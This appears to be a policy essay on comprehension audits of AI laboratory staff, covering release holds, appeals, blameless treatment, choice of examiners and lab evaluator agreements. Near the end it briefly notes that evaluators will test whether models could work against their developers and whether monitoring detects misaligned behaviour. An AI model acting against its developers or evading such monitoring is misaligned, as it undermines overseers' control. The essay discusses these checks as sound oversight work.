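"Unable to assess" applies when the meeting doesn't take place in the time allowed. It carries the same hold as a failure, so a team gains nothing by being too busy to attend.

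After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the organisation withdraws affected releases and adds safeguards.

If every new model passes through one shared tool, the hold after a failed audit of that tool could stop the whole laboratory. Auditors who know this may hesitate to fail anyone and may give a conditional pass instead. An organisation can limit the problem by recording in advance which releases depend on which contributions, so that a hold covers only the affected releases. It should also check whether conditional passes become more common just before major releases.

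### From a failed audit to a release

Case A, the fictional audit of a program that ranks experiment runs, ends with a failure because nobody knew that the program filled in missing scores for unfinished runs. The timeline below continues the story with invented dates and numbers.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The audit meeting reveals the gap |
| 3 | The auditors send the team a draft report and allow five days for corrections |
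| 8 | The final report records a failure. The program stops promoting models, and an executive has until day 30 to get the problem fixed |
| 12 | The team checks all 40 past promotions and finds three unfinished runs, one of which has become a release candidate |
| 17 | The team changes the program to exclude unfinished runs and tests the release candidate properly |
| 21 | The auditors hold a follow-up meeting |
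| 22 | The auditors verify the remedy, and the restrictions end |

The proposal requires the organisation to act on a finding once it is final, so the program could keep passing untested models to other teams for the first eight days. The auditors should report a live fault on the day they find it, and whoever runs the shared queue should be able to stop promotions immediately. Neither step has to wait for a grade, because this is ordinary bug handling.

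The team can also narrow the hold as it learns more. On day 12 it learns that 37 of the promoted models had finished their runs and won with real scores. Only the other three still need attention, so releases that depend on the 37 could go ahead.

By day 21 the team has had nearly two weeks to rehearse explaining the rule for unfinished runs, so the auditors should ask about a new case, such as a run whose training finishes but whose safety test crashes. If the corrected program checks only whether training finished, it will still give that run a made-up safety score. A team that understands the original fault will see that the program has to check for missing scores.

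Bodkin and colleagues limit the follow-up to the required remedy. This saves time, but in the first audit, the auditors found the gap in the only place they happened to examine closely, so the follow-up should include at least one question about a part of the code that the first meeting didn't cover.

A successful follow-up shows that the team understands the work now, but lifting the hold does not validate the original approval, which was given without that understanding. The approver should decide again whether to sign, and should be free to refuse.

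### When the person who understood the work has left

If the person responsible for a contribution has left, the auditors check the records to confirm that this person was responsible. Colleagues who keep building on the work then have a set time to learn it (two months for important systems).

During that time, the rubric gives a team a conditional pass instead of a fail if a departure caused a gap in its understanding of the core architecture. This is fair to the remaining staff, who did nothing wrong. But a system that nobody can explain is equally risky whatever the reason, and a conditional pass doesn't stop a release. For critical systems, the team could keep running the existing version during those two months but not release changes to the part that nobody understands.

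The best time to check a successor's understanding is before the original researcher leaves. The successor can explain the work back to the researcher, who corrects any mistakes. This takes less effort than an audit because the researcher already knows the answers. If someone leaves suddenly, the successor has to reconstruct the reasoning from the code, logs and notes. If that proves impossible, the organisation may have to replace the component.

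### Appeals

Contributors first see the draft report and can request corrections. If they or their managers still disagree with the final version, they can appeal to an audit review board. The board will typically meet both sides and can order a new audit by different auditors. Bodkin and colleagues want the board to rely mainly on the original meeting, because the team would have more time to study before a new audit.

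A recording can show that an auditor misunderstood an answer or misread the code. It is less helpful when a contributor says they knew the answer but panicked. In that case, the board could look for notes or messages written during the work that show the contributor understood it.

The number of appeals will be a poor measure of whether the grades are fair. Restrictions stay in force during an appeal, so a team that can learn the missing material in three days will often do that instead of contesting the grade. Teams also won't appeal a pass they didn't deserve. The board should therefore review a random sample of recordings, including those of checks that teams passed.

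### Can the hold be binding and the treatment blameless?

An approver who could lose a bonus over a failed audit has a reason to study the work, but also a reason to hide what they don't know. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this hiding by not blaming individuals for a failed audit. The pressure to improve comes instead from putting the work on hold.

American aviation offers a partial precedent for recording a failure without penalising it. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator records the violation. But these pilots report themselves, whereas auditors choose whom to examine. The waiver also excludes violations that reveal a lack of competence, and a failed comprehension check may be more like one of these than an honest mistake.

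That exclusion suggests that blameless treatment has limits. An organisation can forgive an approver who fails once, but it can't let someone who repeatedly fails keep approving safety evaluations. Losing that authority will feel like a punishment whatever the policy calls it, so the policy should state in advance when approvers will lose it and how they can regain it. Blameless treatment also shouldn't protect someone who fakes decision notes or secretly has an AI answer the auditors' questions.

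A hold affects people even without formal penalties, because everyone waiting for the release will know which team caused the delay, and the audit report goes to the team's managers, who may also write its performance reviews. Leaving individual names out of the report would help a little. It would help more to check a year later whether the rule against retaliation is working, by seeing whether people who attended failed audits received lower ratings or fewer promotions than comparable colleagues.

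Staff may be especially reluctant to admit ignorance to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The company said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a laboratory that wants candid answers in an audit needs to tell employees in writing what they may discuss with the auditors.

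Both principles can probably be kept if the consequences fall on the release schedule and the managers responsible for it. But nobody has tested this with comprehension audits, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose won't settle it, because it would not block any work.

### The danger of scapegoating

A check could also make it easier to blame people for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a human is accountable for a system they cannot understand or control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

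Bodkin and colleagues reply that researchers are supposed to understand and control their own contributions, and that the audit doesn't require them to explain what no one in the field can explain. Responsibility also rests with the whole team, and the organisation has to provide the remedy. In their view, audits protect staff by countering the pressure to delegate ever more to AI.

This is a good reply for a team that chose its own design, pace and use of agents, but it is less convincing for an approver whose workload somebody else sets. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled after an executive set a target for output. If an audit at such a company found that a reviewer didn't understand a change, making the reviewer study it would not reduce the workload that caused the problem. The audit report should state how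 much time the approver had and who set the workload, and the executive responsible for the remedy should be able to change that workload.

Collective responsibility also protects the team better than it protects a single named approver. Passing the audit could even leave that person worse off, because after an accident a company could cite the audit as proof that they understood the risk. The protection against retaliation should cover refusals to sign as well as failed audits, because otherwise approvers would be responsible for research they couldn't safely refuse to approve.

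### Who should run the check

The possible examiners have different weaknesses.

| Examiner | Expertise | Access | Independence | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approver's own team | Knows the work best | Complete | Weak, since everyone wants the same release | No new risk |
| Internal audit function | Can borrow researchers from other teams | Complete if leadership allows it | Exposed to pressure from management | Information stays in the company |
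| Embedded outside evaluators | Scarce, and they need time to learn the company's systems | Depends on the agreement | Better, unless they rely on the company for money or access | Needs limits on what they publish |
| Licensed body | Would have to recruit from the same small pool | Law could guarantee it | Strongest if the company can't choose its examiner | Law could set the rules |

Only the approver's own team can realistically run the check for routine approvals, and a colleague who hasn't worked on the contribution should ask the questions. Audits need more independence. An organisation could start with internal auditors and have outsiders grade some of the recordings without seeing the original grades. If the outsiders fail noticeably more teams, the internal auditors are probably too lenient.

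Two recent arrangements show how much the terms given to outsiders matter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence, among other qualities, as things evaluators need, and rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, it can also explain publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

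METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish. Another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie.

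OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One term he quotes would seriously hinder a comprehension audit. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

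In a comprehension audit, nearly all the evidence comes from discussions with employees. Under such a rule, the auditors in Case A could independently establish what the code does with unfinished runs, but not that the team lead had described it wrongly. The team lead's error was the finding that mattered, and OpenAI could prevent them from publishing it. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Even if nothing were published, an audit could still lead to a hold inside the company, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had respected it.

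A hold depends on the people who enforce it. Bodkin and colleagues give that job to research and engineering leaders, who may want the release as much as anyone, while the auditors monitor compliance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Anyone who lifts a hold early should have to notify the review board in writing.

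A licensed examiner could be harder to ignore. Bodkin and colleagues favour eventually making audits by accredited outside auditors mandatory, and think the protection is strongest when the laboratory can't choose its auditor. But they acknowledge that few organisations have the expertise, and that those that do have few possible clients. A mandate introduced now might produce superficial audits by people who can't follow the work.

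### Legal duties and laboratory commitments

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a legal duty to understand AI. Langer and colleagues reproduce its text, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output and decide not to use it. For some uses of biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This resembles a sign-off, but neither person has to demonstrate that they understood the particular match.

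Article 14 probably doesn't apply to the approval of internal AI research. It covers oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use, in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine. AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act generally exempts research and development before a system goes on the market. But an AI that grades employees' answers might be high-risk, because the list includes systems that evaluate workers' performance.

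Even where Article 14 does apply, Langer and colleagues warn that almost any arrangement could count as compliant until there are concrete standards. Voluntary certification doesn't fill the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it covers whether management processes exist, not what staff understand. They suggest adding comprehension audits to the standard as further controls.

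The laboratories' commitments of September 2026 do not include testing human understanding either, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models' alignment during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman said that OpenAI would also adopt the approach. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators.

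Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on evidence of staff understanding. The plans for Apollo's and METR's parts of OpenAI's first assessments include no such condition. Apollo will examine whether models could work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it, while METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a large training run and test the monitoring. But OpenAI's assessors can already talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR. A pilot comprehension audit could build on either arrangement, though at OpenAI the auditors would first need different terms for publishing what employees tell them.
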